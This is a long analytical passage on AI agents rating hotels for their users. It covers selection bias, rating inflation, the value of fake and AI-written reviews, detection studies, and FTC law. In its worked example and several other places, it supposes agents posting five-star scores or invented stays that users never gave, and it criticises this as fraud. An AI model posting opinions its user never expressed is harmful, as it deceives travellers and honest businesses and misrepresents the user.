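One objection is that this demands too much for a hotel review, since people delegate far more serious things. Banks pay bills under standing orders, and assistants write letters for their employers to sign. In Ludwig's own example, a homeowner gives someone power of attorney to complete a house sale, and when that person signs the papers, the owner has sold the house. On this view, if Ana can sell her home through a proxy, she can also rate a hotel through one.

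A sale or payment takes effect whatever the principal thinks about it. Once the bank has sent the money, Ana's debt is settled, even if she has forgotten that she owed it. But a hotel review is supposed to tell travellers what a guest experienced and thought of it, and Ana can't authorise an agent to have that experience for her the way she can authorise it to spend her money.

Only some letters written by an assistant count as the sender's own statements. An assistant can accept an invitation in Ana's name because the acceptance creates a commitment that she can keep. If the assistant writes a reference for a former colleague whom Ana has never thought about, her signature misleads the employer who reads it. Recipients of business letters also often know that assistants draft them, and they can write back to check.

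*Proxy Responsibility* (Garcia-Godinez, 2026) gives a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson as one example of acting through others. The jurors can leave the speaking to one person, but if the foreperson announced a verdict before they had discussed the case, the jury wouldn't have reached one, even if the jurors would have agreed with it. An agent with a standing instruction to rate hotels is in the same position as a foreperson who announces a verdict before the jury has discussed the case.

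Ana could reply that she'll take responsibility for whatever her agent posts. That matters because it would give travellers and hotels someone to hold to account. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, however, argues that treating chatbots as people's proxies can't settle who is responsible for what the chatbots say. A user who puts her own name to the post seems an easier case than a company chatbot talking to strangers, because readers at least know whom to ask.

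But a promise to stand by every post isn't evidence of whether the lift worked. It is also hard to keep. If a traveller complains about a five-star rating that Ana never saw, she can only honestly say that her agent chose it and she doesn't know why.

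## What a star rating tells its readers, and how agents could change it

Most travellers skip Ana's review and use the hotel's average rating to estimate what they would think of the place themselves. That estimate can be badly wrong even if every review is authentic, because the guests who post differ from those who don't. This is called selection bias. Agents could reduce it by asking every guest for an opinion, or they could introduce a larger distortion by posting scores that no guest gave.

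Sterner's survey *Biases in online reputation systems* (2026) treats each rating as the seller's true quality plus an error. As ratings accumulate, their average approaches the true quality if the errors average zero, aren't too large, and are independent of one another. Selection bias pushes the errors in one direction, so they don't average out. When raters copy each other, their errors aren't independent. Collecting more ratings of the same kind fixes neither problem; it only reduces the effect of random errors, such as those caused by a guest's bad mood.

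### Who posts and who stays silent

On most sites, five stars is the most common rating, a smaller group of ratings are one star, and few fall in between, so a bar chart of them looks like the letter J. *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2018) examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found that this pattern is widespread.

A controlled experiment with a music CD suggests that a J-shaped chart does not simply show that people love or hate what they buy. Everyone in the group had to review the CD, and their scores formed a single hump. Only 3% gave it five stars, and 7% gave it one. Amazon's ratings of the same CD formed a J and had a higher average.

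Two biases explain the difference between these results. People mostly buy what they expect to like, which Sterner calls acquisition bias, and buyers with extreme experiences are more likely to post, which he calls underreporting bias. The experiment removed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributes. Agents can affect only underreporting bias. If every guest of Ana's hotel gave a score, the ratings would still leave out people who hate city-centre hotels, though few of them will read its reviews.

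It is less clear why customers with moderate experiences don't post reviews. The usual explanation is that praising or complaining is more satisfying than reporting an adequate experience. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) tests another explanation, that these customers are more likely to drop out of the pool of potential reviewers as time passes. If that is right, many of them would have responded if asked early enough.

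Silence can also hide dissatisfaction. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, analysed 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002. Buyers left a comment in 68% of them, and 99% of those comments were positive. At that time buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who complained risked a bad rating in return. The researchers sorted the auctions into 25 patterns by what each side posted, if anything, and who posted first. They then estimated the mix of private experiences most likely to have produced those patterns. In their most detailed model, an estimated 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied.

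About 10,800 buyers were dissatisfied to some degree, but only 354 posted a neutral or negative comment. If the buyers who posted praise meant it, the other 10,400 or so were among the 16,448 who posted nothing, and made up over 60% of that group. An agent that assumed silent buyers were satisfied would therefore have been wrong about most of them.

The estimate depends on a model. eBay has since stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, but the gap didn't close. According to Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014), 0.39% of 44 million US transactions in October 2011 drew negative feedback, while buyers or sellers formally disputed 1%. People who complain in public can still face harassment or even a lawsuit, and they can avoid those risks by saying nothing.

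### What happens when someone asks

An agent that asks Ana for her opinion does what many companies already do by email. Two large experiments show how much such requests correct the bias that arises because only some customers choose to post ratings.

*Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions* (Karaman, 2021) uses data that researchers usually lack, the private opinions of customers who never posted a review. A group with more than 4,000 hotels asked guests to rate their stay from 1 to 10 in a survey that only the company would see. Between January 2014 and May 2015, it invited a random quarter of 389,789 survey takers to also post a public review. The others could still post one on the hotel's website without an invitation.

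Karaman's estimates imply that a guest with a private score of 7 had about a 0.2% chance of posting a review unasked, compared with 1.5% for a guest with a score of 1 and 0.6% for a guest with a 10. After an invitation, the chances rose to about 37% for a score of 7, 59% for a 1 and 60% for a 10, so the lukewarm guests had the largest proportional increase. Karaman also measured how far reviewers' private scores differed from those of all survey takers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The difference was 0.078 for uninvited reviewers and 0.016 for invited ones.

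However, invited reviews overstated the average private score by the same amount as uninvited ones, even though their distributions differed a good deal. Without invitations, the surplus of angry guests had partly offset the surplus of delighted ones. The invitations would therefore have given a truer picture only to travellers who looked at the bar chart. Even the private scores came from a select group, since only about 2% of guests answered the survey and Karaman studied only loyalty programme members.

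Offering money persuades some otherwise silent guests to post reviews. *More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) analyses an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on homes that had no reviews yet. Guests who hadn't posted after eight or nine days got a reminder, and for a random half of some 650,000 listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review, good or bad. The coupon raised the share of guests who posted from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41. If it didn't change the ratings other guests gave, the additional reviews averaged about 4.28. Airbnb's ordinary reviewers were therefore a little more positive than guests overall, whereas Karaman's uninvited reviewers included too many angry guests, so the direction of selection bias varies from site to site.

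Later guests hardly benefited from the extra reviews. Each extra review brought a listing about 9% more bookings over 120 days, but these were for shorter stays, and the total nights sold didn't detectably change. Guests who booked homes in the coupon group complained as often as others and came back to Airbnb slightly less. Fradkin and Holtz explain that most of these homes would soon have had a review anyway, and that Airbnb showed stars only after three ratings and rounded them to the nearest half. The coupon also failed to get reviews from many of the guests travellers most needed to hear from, since even in the coupon group, those who had complained to customer service were less likely to post one.

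More ratings are therefore worth little in themselves. Choi, Kim and Seo (2026), in *Do Review Solicitations Elicit Reviews Where They Matter for Sales*, point out that companies aim review requests at reviewers, but the benefit goes to future buyers. An agent that asks Ana to rate a hotel with 5,000 ratings takes up her time for almost no gain to anyone, while her rating of a guesthouse with only three could change where the next traveller stays.

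### A worked example

Suppose a hotel has had 2,000 guests. If all of them rated it, 200 would give it five stars, 1,500 four stars and 300 one star. The true average is (200 × 5 + 1,500 × 4 + 300 × 1) / 2,000 = 3.65.

Without agents, 10% of the delighted and angry guests post ratings, but only 1% of the contented ones do. That makes 20 fives, 15 fours and 30 ones, or 65 ratings with an average of 2.92. The contented guests are three-quarters of all guests but post less than a quarter of the ratings.

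Now suppose every guest has an agent that asks for a score and posts the answer, and 60% of each group reply. The site receives 1,200 ratings with an average of 3.65, which is the true value. The average is accurate because every group replies at the same rate. If only 5% of each group replied, the average would still be 3.65, but from 100 ratings.

Finally, suppose the agents post without asking. The 65 guests who would have posted on their own still do, and agents post five stars for 20% of the 1,935 silent guests because they found no complaint in those guests' email. That adds 387 five-star ratings and brings the average to 4.70.

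| | Ratings | Share with one star | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all guests think | 2,000 | 15% | 3.65 |
| No agents | 65 | 46% | 2.92 |
| Agents ask everyone, 60% of each group reply | 1,200 | 15% | 3.65 |
| Agents post five stars for 20% of silent guests | 452 | 7% | 4.70 |

The default fives make the average less accurate than it was without agents, 1.05 stars too high instead of 0.73 too low. They also hide the hotel's problem, since nearly one guest in six was angry enough to give one star, but only one in fifteen ratings on the chart is one star.

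Equal response rates are an optimistic assumption. In Karaman's data, about 60% of invited guests with extreme scores replied, compared with about 40% of those with scores of 7 or 8, roughly four stars. At those rates, the hotel would get 900 ratings with an average of 3.53, so asking would still be a large improvement on 2.92.

Lowering the agents' default from five stars to four would not solve the problem, because they would still post the same score for any hotel. For this hotel, the average would be 3.85, which is closer to the truth than the 2.92 without agents, but only because most of its guests happen to think it deserves four stars.

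At a second hotel, 200 guests would give five stars, 300 would give four and 1,500 would give one. Its true average is 1.85, 1.80 stars below the first hotel's. Without agents, it would show 1.51, and the gap would be 1.41 stars. If agents posted five stars for 20% of its silent guests, it would show 3.88, and the gap would shrink to 0.82. Travellers use ratings to tell hotels apart, and default scores make a terrible hotel look fairly good.

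Even when agents ask guests for their honest scores, the ratings can mislead if only some guests have agents. Suppose two identical hotels have guests with the opinions in the table. One attracts business travellers whose agents ask them for scores, and the other attracts families who don't use agents. The site shows 3.65 for the first and 2.92 for the second, so travellers will conclude that the first is better. On a site where ordinary reviewers are too positive, as on Airbnb, the hotel whose guests were asked would look worse. The problem shrinks as more guests use agents, or if the site shows how each rating was collected.

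### Rating inflation

Scores can also lose meaning as raters change their standards. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire people for jobs such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs that earned a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The workers may have improved, so the paper also examines other evidence of what employers thought.

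The text of the reviews was one source of evidence. Employers who called work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. The researchers trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the stars from the words, then applied it to later reviews. The words had become somewhat more positive, but the stars had risen much more, and the researchers attribute over half of the rise to rating inflation.

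The marketplace also began asking employers for a private score that workers couldn't see. Private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave that worker four or more stars.

Filippas and colleagues think employers are reluctant to harm the workers they rate. As five stars becomes normal, a four-star rating does more harm, so kind employers stop giving it, which makes it more harmful still. After ten months, the marketplace started publishing the private scores as averages over batches of employers, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. The scores immediately began to rise. Employers had no reason to fear retaliation, but they knew a low score would now count against the worker.

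Ana is in a similar position with the hotel's kind receptionist. If she knows the score will be public, telling her agent "four stars" is as awkward as clicking the fourth star herself, so an agent that asks for her rating won't stop ratings from inflating. Agents that give five stars by default would speed up the inflation. If hundreds of them give the hotel five stars, Ana's honest four-star rating begins to look like a complaint, and she has more reason to round it up.

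On a site with inflated ratings, readers learn most from the few guests who give fewer than five stars. Suppose 90% of guests give five stars to a good hotel and 80% give five to a mediocre one. A five-star rating then raises the odds that a hotel is good by only an eighth (90/80 = 1.125), while a lower rating halves them (10/20 = 0.5). An agent that posts five stars by default replaces the lower ratings its users would have given, so readers lose that information.

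### A hundred ratings that count as nine

Readers trust an average more when it is based on many ratings, and they are right to if the ratings are independent. If the ratings' errors are correlated, the number of ratings shown on the site overstates how much evidence there is.

Let r be the correlation between the errors in any two ratings of the same hotel. It is 0 if each guest errs separately and 1 if all of them make the same mistake. Suppose each rating's error has a variance of 1, of which a part r is common to all the ratings and the rest, 1 − r, belongs to that rating alone. Averaging n ratings divides the individual part by n but leaves the common part untouched, so the variance of the average is r + (1 − r)/n. An average of m independent ratings has a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent ratings that would be just as informative:

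m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 100 and r = 0.1, m is 100/10.9, so the 100 ratings are worth about 9 independent ones. A thousand would be worth only 9.9, and no number would be worth more than 1/r, which is 10. If single ratings typically miss the truth by one star, the average of 100 independent ratings misses by about 0.1 stars, while the average of these 100 misses by about 0.33.

People's ratings are already correlated to some extent, because people read earlier reviews before they post. Sterner describes a field experiment on a social news site in which researchers gave some posts a positive first vote, which made later positive votes 32% more likely. Karaman found the same tendency in hotel guests. Those who posted uninvited had to pass the hotel's current average on the way to the form, and they moved their own scores towards it. Among guests who had privately given 6 out of 10,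 23% of the uninvited reviewers raised their score when they posted it, compared with 4% of invited reviewers, who didn't see the average. (In this case, herding did some good. It pulled in the extreme scores and made the uninvited reviews more representative than they would have been.)

An agent can protect Ana from this influence by asking for her score before she sees anyone else's. But agents also introduce shared errors. If fifty guests use the same model with the same standing instruction, their agents will all interpret a confirmation email and an absence of complaints the same way. Platforms can reduce herding among human reviewers by hiding earlier reviews until the guest has posted, but that wouldn't help here, because the agents agree without seeing each other's reviews.

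Some shared errors do more damage than others. Röttger and colleagues found that AI drafts made writers sound more optimistic. If a model makes every hotel's reviews more optimistic by the same amount, the hotels stay in the same order. But a mistake about one hotel, such as "quiet rooms" copied from its website into many drafts, changes how that hotel compares with the others.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the true correlation will depend on how much of each score comes from the guest. If an agent asks fifty guests an open question and posts their numbers, the errors in those numbers should be about as independent as the guests are. Karaman's hotel group did nearly the opposite when it filled in the public stars for invited guests by halving their survey score and rounding up. Guests could change the result, but more than 90% of those with a private score of 6 left it alone,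 and Karaman suspects that inertia was part of the reason. Those stars were still based on an answer the guest had given a few minutes earlier. If an agent filled in five stars for everybody, inertia would leave the same error in every review.

### Whether the effort of posting is informative

Writing a review takes a few minutes, so a guest who writes one shows that the experience mattered to them. In Karaman's data, a guest with a score of 1 was over six times as likely to post unasked as a guest with a 7. If agents make posting effortless, travellers can no longer assume that a reviewer cared much about the experience, and serious grievances will be mixed with idle remarks that guests made because an agent asked.

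When an agent posts a review, readers lose some information about how much the guest cared, because posting no longer takes the guest any effort. But the score and the text already carry most of that information. A furious guest gives one star and can say why. Effort adds something only when two guests give the same score and one of them cared more, and even then "I missed my train because of the lift" shows it better than the fact that the guest posted a review.

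Whether people make the effort to write a review also depends on things unrelated to the quality of the hotel or product. Sterner describes research by Brandes and Dover which found that hotel guests were more likely to write a review when it was raining at home, and that the ratings they gave on those days were lower. On eBay, dissatisfied buyers stayed silent partly because they feared retaliation. Readers can't separate how strongly reviewers felt from the effects of weather, free time or fear of retaliation.

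Readers would learn nothing from the effort of posting a rating unless they also knew how many customers hadn't posted one. Thirty one-star ratings out of 65 mean something very different for a hotel that has had 65 guests than for one that has had 2,000, but the two hotels look alike on a site that shows only the ratings. Dellarocas and Wood recommended that eBay publish the number of transactions that received no feedback. With that number, a traveller could see that 1,935 guests of the hotel in the worked example hadn't left a rating.

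Agents can make that figure more useful by asking users for ratings, or less useful by posting default scores. If an agent asks Ana and she declines to answer, her silence is still informative, since she may have had nothing to add or preferred not to criticise. If the agent posts five stars for her, the site records an opinion she didn't give, and readers can't tell that she stayed silent. Either way, a rating no longer shows that the user made the effort to post it. That loss is worth accepting for 1,200 real answers, but not for default scores, which don't give readers any real opinions.

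### What false ratings cost

Outright fraud gives some idea of what happens when false scores reach buyers. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, examines sellers who bought reviews for their Amazon products through private Facebook groups. Recruits ordered the product, posted five stars and got their money back outside Amazon, so the site marked them as verified buyers. Sellers did this for many kinds of products, including some that already had high ratings and plenty of reviews. The purchased reviews raised a product's average rating only briefly. But when a temporary change in Amazon's policy led it to delete many reviews, the researchers compared products that lost their fake reviews quickly with others that kept them longer, and found that the manipulation had a large effect on sales.

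*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on an imitation of Amazon, in which 10,000 people in the UK each chose among five versions of a product. One version was better than the rest, one was worse and three were average. Participants who saw inflated stars or glowing fake reviews for the worst version were more likely to choose it. The researchers estimate the loss to buyers at about 12 cents for every dollar spent. Frequent online shoppers were affected more, so experience doesn't seem to protect buyers. A short lesson about fake reviews reduced the loss by 44%.

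Honest sellers lose as well. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) describes two ways fake reviews on Amazon do harm. Some buyers believe them and choose worse products. Others stop trusting high ratings and pass over products that earned them. The researchers asked shoppers how many reviews they thought were fake and used the answers in a model of the market. In their simulations, fake reviews moved sales from honest to dishonest sellers and in the end hurt Amazon too. Buyers lost mainly because they made worse purchases, and less because they had grown suspicious.

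Sterner's survey cites estimates that between 5% and 33% of reviews are fake, though the top figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement. Sterner expects the share to rise unless platforms get better at detection, because language models have made convincing text almost free to produce. He cites a laboratory game in which players could pay to alter their own ratings. They did so more when it was cheaper, and when it cost little, the other players took less notice of ratings and cooperated less.

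An invented review that Ana's agent posts for her cousin's guesthouse is also fraud, even if the motive is friendly. If the guesthouse has four ratings averaging 3.5, one false five-star rating raises the average to 3.8.

The cost estimates from Amazon don't carry over directly to default fives, because no seller pays for them and every hotel receives them. But in the worked example, the worse hotel gains more. Three-quarters of its guests would give it one star, yet its rating rises by 2.37 stars, from 1.51 to 3.88, while the better hotel's rises by 1.78. Owners who spend money on repairs and staff would get less for it, since a neglected hotel would have nearly the same score.

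Default scores could also let sellers profit from fake reviews for longer. According to Sterner, low-quality sellers often profit only briefly from fake reviews, because the extra customers are disappointed and some of them post genuine complaints. This correction depends on disappointed customers writing reviews. Agents that ask them for their opinion would bring in more complaints, and sooner. If agents instead post five stars for those who keep quiet, the genuine complaints have to outweigh both the seller's fake reviews and the agents' ratings.

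## How reviews written with language models differ from other reviews

An AI agent can draft a review of a hotel where its user stayed, or of a stay that never happened. People also wrote fake reviews long before language models existed. Whether AI wrote a review is therefore a separate question from whether the customer had the experience it describes. Most of the research measures whether AI wrote the text, but much of the worry about AI reviews is that the experience may be invented.

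### How common they are

Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, estimated the share of AI-written reviews by running ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, on 79,233 Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants and 124,513 Amazon reviews of camera and video equipment. On Yelp, the share it flagged rose from about 1.5% in July 2022 to 2.3% a year later, with a brief peak of 3.5% in between. On Amazon, it rose from about 3% to 6%. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so most of the flags before then were probably mistakes.

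Such mistakes matter a great deal when AI reviews are rare. Let p be the true share of AI-written reviews, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human reviews that it flags by mistake. The detector then flags a share s of all reviews:

s = pd + (1 − p)f, so p = (s − f) / (d − f)

If ZeroGPT caught every AI review on Yelp, AI would have written (0.023 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.015), or 0.8%, of all reviews there, where 0.023 is the share ZeroGPT flagged and 0.015 is its false positive rate. People would then have written nearly two-thirds of the flagged reviews. If ZeroGPT caught only half of the AI reviews, AI would have written 1.6% of the total. The same assumptions give 3.1% and 6.4% for Amazon. Nobody knows what share of real AI reviews ZeroGPT catches, because we can't tell which reviews AI wrote. ZeroGPT also needs a minimum amount of text, and 23% of the Yelp reviews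 were too short for it.

*Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025) reports a later count by Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software. The software flagged 909 of 30,000 reviews of bestselling products as AI-generated. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the reviews it judged human, and 93% carried Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge. Sellers who secretly refund recruited reviewers would produce this pattern, but so would satisfied customers who used ChatGPT to write their reviews. Knight and colleagues did not find that AI-generated reviews in their samples were more likely to give five stars.

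Platforms can count only the AI-generated reviews they catch. Tripadvisor (2025) reports removing 214,000 reviews as AI-generated in 2024, about 0.7% of the 31.1 million it received. Its head of trust and safety said that removing them helps users avoid a "sea of sameness", an objection to the wording that also applies to AI-generated reviews from honest guests. Other AI-generated reviews describe experiences that are clearly false. Fortune (2024) reported that DoubleVerify, which checks online advertising for fraud, had found tens of thousands of AI-generated reviews promoting thousands of malicious apps.

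These counts are much lower than the 23% of reviewers who told Bazaarvoice that they use AI at least sometimes. The figures don't necessarily conflict, because many of those reviewers use AI only occasionally or only for grammar, and a detector may classify a lightly corrected review as human-written. The counts also stop in 2025, so today's share may well be higher.

Researchers can also estimate the AI share of a large body of text without judging any single document. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024, AI had helped with roughly 18% of the text in US consumers' complaints about financial companies. People probably want more help with a formal complaint to a bank than with a short hotel review, so the figure doesn't carry over to reviews. But it does suggest that many people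 with a grievance use AI to express it.

Lerman and colleagues compared Trustpilot reviews from the week before and the week after ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. They did not examine the text for signs of AI. Better or cheaper models should help people who mass-produce reviews, who would mostly post unverified ones, so verified reviews serve as a control group. After the ten dates, unverified ratings fell by an average of 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. Model releases accounted for most of the effect.

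Lerman and colleagues suspect that businesses used the new models to attack competitors. Some of the extra one-star reviews may instead have come from genuinely unhappy customers who found complaining easier with a better chatbot. The reviews didn't become detectably longer or more alike. The method detects only changes around the ten dates, so it can't measure how many reviews AI wrote in total.

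### Whether people or machines can tell

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test with product reviews, in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*. They studied 1,000 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, which averaged 30 words and often contained misspellings. They then gave product descriptions to OpenAI's o1 model and told it to write reviews in the same style, with about five mistakes for every ten reviews. The test combined 25 of these with 25 real reviews.

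The 288 participants, all adults in the UK, read all 50 reviews in random order, marked each as real or fake, and rated their confidence. They were right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They marked 66% of the real reviews and 64% of the generated ones as real. Their average confidence was 67%, but participants who were more confident or knew language models well did no better than the others.

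Participants were more suspicious of reviews with higher star ratings. As ratings rose, they correctly identified real reviews less often (a correlation of −0.72) and generated reviews more often (0.75). Honest praise for a hotel therefore risks being mistaken for a fake, and an invented complaint about a competitor is likely to pass as real.

Seven language models judged the same reviews three times each and scored between 36% and 50%. Most of them labelled nearly every review as real. The o1 model recognised its own reviews only once in 75 attempts.

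Every generated review in this test was also invented, and participants had to imagine they were looking for fakes on behalf of Amazon. The results show that an invented review can pass for a real one, at least when someone writes the prompt carefully. The test included no honest reviews drafted by AI, so it doesn't show how readers would judge them.

People do about as badly with other kinds of text. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants tried to tell whether a person or AI had written self-descriptions, and were right 50–52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy to only about 55%. A review of such tests, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes one in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. But Dibia also reports that people who use language models for writing every day are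 good at spotting AI-written non-fiction. Meng and colleagues may have found no such advantage because a 30-word review contains few clues.

The result for machines is out of date. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked 72 models who had written a document's prose and who had come up with its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got both answers right 27% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and 91% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In a larger test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and mislabeled one of 9,687 human texts as AI-written. GPT-4o scored 50% on the Amazon reviews and 55% here on who wrote the prose, so most of the improvement since then seems to come from better models rather than easier texts.

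But their documents averaged 751 words, compared with 33 for the average Trustpilot review, and included essays, news and fiction but no product reviews. Detectors can also do worse on text unlike their training data. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained a detector on generated Google reviews. It scored 99.98% on similar reviews (on a measure that combines missed AI texts with false alarms), but it did worse on a collection of Reddit posts, news and film reviews.

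Distinguishing prose from ideas is useful for reviews like Ana's. When a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 correctly credited the ideas to a person in 99% of cases and the prose to AI in 81%. If this worked for short reviews, a platform could distinguish drafts based on a guest's notes from drafts a model made up. It still couldn't tell whether the guest had stayed at the hotel, because Ana could invent a weekend at her cousin's guesthouse and dictate it to her agent, and the ideas would still come from a person.

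### How readers react when they suspect AI

Readers think less of reviews that they believe AI wrote. Knight and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, reviews that ZeroGPT flagged as AI-written received fewer "useful" votes on Yelp (by 0.17 standard deviations) and fewer "helpful" votes on Amazon (by 0.14). These figures alone can't show whether readers were put off by the text itself or by the suspicion that AI had written it.

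In an experiment, Knight and colleagues showed people human-written and AI-written reviews and varied what they said about who had written them. Participants rated a review as less useful and less persuasive when they believed ChatGPT had written it. The actual author made no difference to their ratings.

In a second experiment, participants penalised reviews they thought AI had written and, to a lesser extent, those they thought it had only edited. Both penalties largely disappeared when participants also learned that a review came from a "verified in-person experience". Readers apparently cared more about whether the customer had been there in person than about who worded the review.

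If travellers know that Ana stayed at the hotel, she therefore loses little by admitting that an agent helped her write the review. But the researchers told participants that the experience was real. Readers of online reviews have less assurance, since even reviews that sellers have bought can carry a "Verified Purchase" badge on Amazon.

### How the text changes

Earlier studies summarised by Lerman and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews were more readable and coherent than human ones but less specific and emotional. Many of these studies used reviews that researchers had generated themselves. Those reviews had no real experience to draw details from, so the comparison can't show how AI changes an honest customer's text.

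*The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) provides a better comparison. The researchers started with 56,593 Tripadvisor hotel reviews from 2002 to 2012, long before ChatGPT, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produce a rewrite and a generated version of each. For the rewrite, the model received the guest's text and star ratings and had to turn them into a coherent review that matched the stars. For the generated version, it received only the guest's ratings of things like service and cleanliness, along with basic facts such as the hotel's name, location and class.

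| | Guest's own text | AI rewrite | Generated from ratings and hotel data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 188 | 265 | 201 |
| Different words used across all reviews | 193,493 | 103,269 | 18,299 |
| Average similarity between two reviews (1 = identical) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Emotions that dominated at least one review, out of 28 | 22 | 14 | 9 |

Rewriting made the reviews longer, more alike and narrower in emotional range, with admiration by far the most common emotion. Reviews generated from ratings were even more alike. The rewrites used about half as many different words as the originals, though some of the lost words were probably misspellings. The generated reviews used less than a tenth as many. A rewrite can keep a guest's remark about a drunken wedding party, but a review generated only from "sleep quality: 2" can't include that detail because it isn't in the rating.

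The guests' scores stayed the same in all three versions, so the similarity of the text doesn't reduce the number of independent ratings the way shared errors in the scores would. But readers lose some of the detail that helps them understand a score.

AI help may also change which points a reviewer raises. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) compares reports on research papers submitted to AI conferences. At ICLR, reports written with AI help mentioned originality less often and focused more on substance, but the study found no direct effect on scores. Reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't, so AI may not be the cause. If it is, two equally honest reviewers could give the same score but different reasons for it because only one of them used AI.

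### Whether models soften complaints

The rewrites give the most direct evidence, because each describes the same stay as the original. Ziv and colleagues scored the reviews with a program that rates the emotional charge of words. The rewrites scored slightly more positive and less negative than the guests' originals, and the differences were too consistent to be chance. The generated versions also scored more positive and less negative than the originals. Röttger and colleagues found a similar shift towards optimism in political writing.

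The length of the rewrites may explain part of this. The program's negative score reflects the share of a text that is negative, and the rewrites were 41% longer. Suppose Ana writes a 188-word review that includes a 40-word complaint about the lift. The complaint makes up 21% of her review. If the agent keeps those 40 words but expands the review to 265, the complaint makes up only 15%, and a traveller who skims the review is more likely to miss it.

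The model's instructions may explain some of the remaining difference. Ziv and colleagues told the model to match the text to the star rating, and 72% of the guests had given four or five stars. That instruction could lead a model to tone down an angry paragraph in a four-star review, because the anger doesn't seem to fit the rating.

The evidence shows a mild shift in tone, but not how often models remove facts, because the study did not measure whether rewrites kept particular complaints. A rewrite can be gentler about a lift and still mention that it was out of order all day.

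Models can write harshly when asked. Ziv and colleagues also generated a set of reviews with instructions to be candid and critical, and many of the financial complaints that Liang and colleagues examined were written with AI help. Models seem to soften a text by default when asked to improve it, and this may depend heavily on the wording of the request.

### What the changes do to recommendations

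Travel sites also use reviews to predict which hotels a user will like. Ziv and colleagues trained a prediction model on each user's past ratings, recent reviews by that user, and recent reviews of each hotel, then tested how well it predicted the user's latest rating. Without review text, its typical error was 1.154 stars. With the guests' own text it was 1.014, with the rewrites 1.029, and with the generated versions 1.052. Rewriting therefore removed about 11% of the benefit of having text, and generating the reviews from ratings removed 27%.

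Rewriting reviews hurt performance more when the model had to pick out one hotel that a user had given five stars from a list with 99 others. The model's score, which measures how near the top it ranked the right hotel, rose from 0.061 with no text to 0.078 with the guests' own text. With the rewrites it rose only to 0.067, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The details lost in rewriting may be the ones that distinguish one guest's taste from another's.

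The loss seems to arise mainly in training. A model trained on the guests' own reviews did just as well when the researchers tested it on generated versions (an error of 1.011). Models trained on generated reviews did worse on both kinds. A site that wants good recommendations should therefore keep plenty of reviews in customers' own words for training, even if many of its newer reviews come from agents.

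Even the generated versions started from real guests' ratings, so these results don't show how invented reviews affect recommendations. The generated versions resemble what Ana's agent could write if it knew only her scores. A review of an invented weekend at her cousin's guesthouse would give the model a false score as well as uninformative text.

A generated review can also improve predictions without being more faithful to the guest. When Ziv and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to write the generated reviews in a warm and enthusiastic tone, the error in predicting guests' next scores fell from 1.052 to 1.030, almost as low as with the rewrites. The guests had expressed none of that enthusiasm in the ratings the model received, so a traveller reading the reviews would think they had liked the hotel more than they did.

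## When the law treats a review as fake

Fake-review laws mainly regulate businesses. If Ana's hotel invents a guest and publishes a glowing review in that guest's name, it breaks the law in the United States, the European Union, the UK and Singapore. If Ana herself posts a false review, the main US rule doesn't apply to her. Her agent doesn't clearly fit either case, because a company sells it but Ana tells it what to do.

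### What the FTC rule prohibits

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) took effect on 21 October 2024. Everything it prohibits was already illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but the rule makes it easier to recover money for consumers. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled out one way of doing this, and the main remaining way required two separate proceedings. When a business breaks a specific rule like this one, the FTC can go straight to court for compensation and civil penalties.

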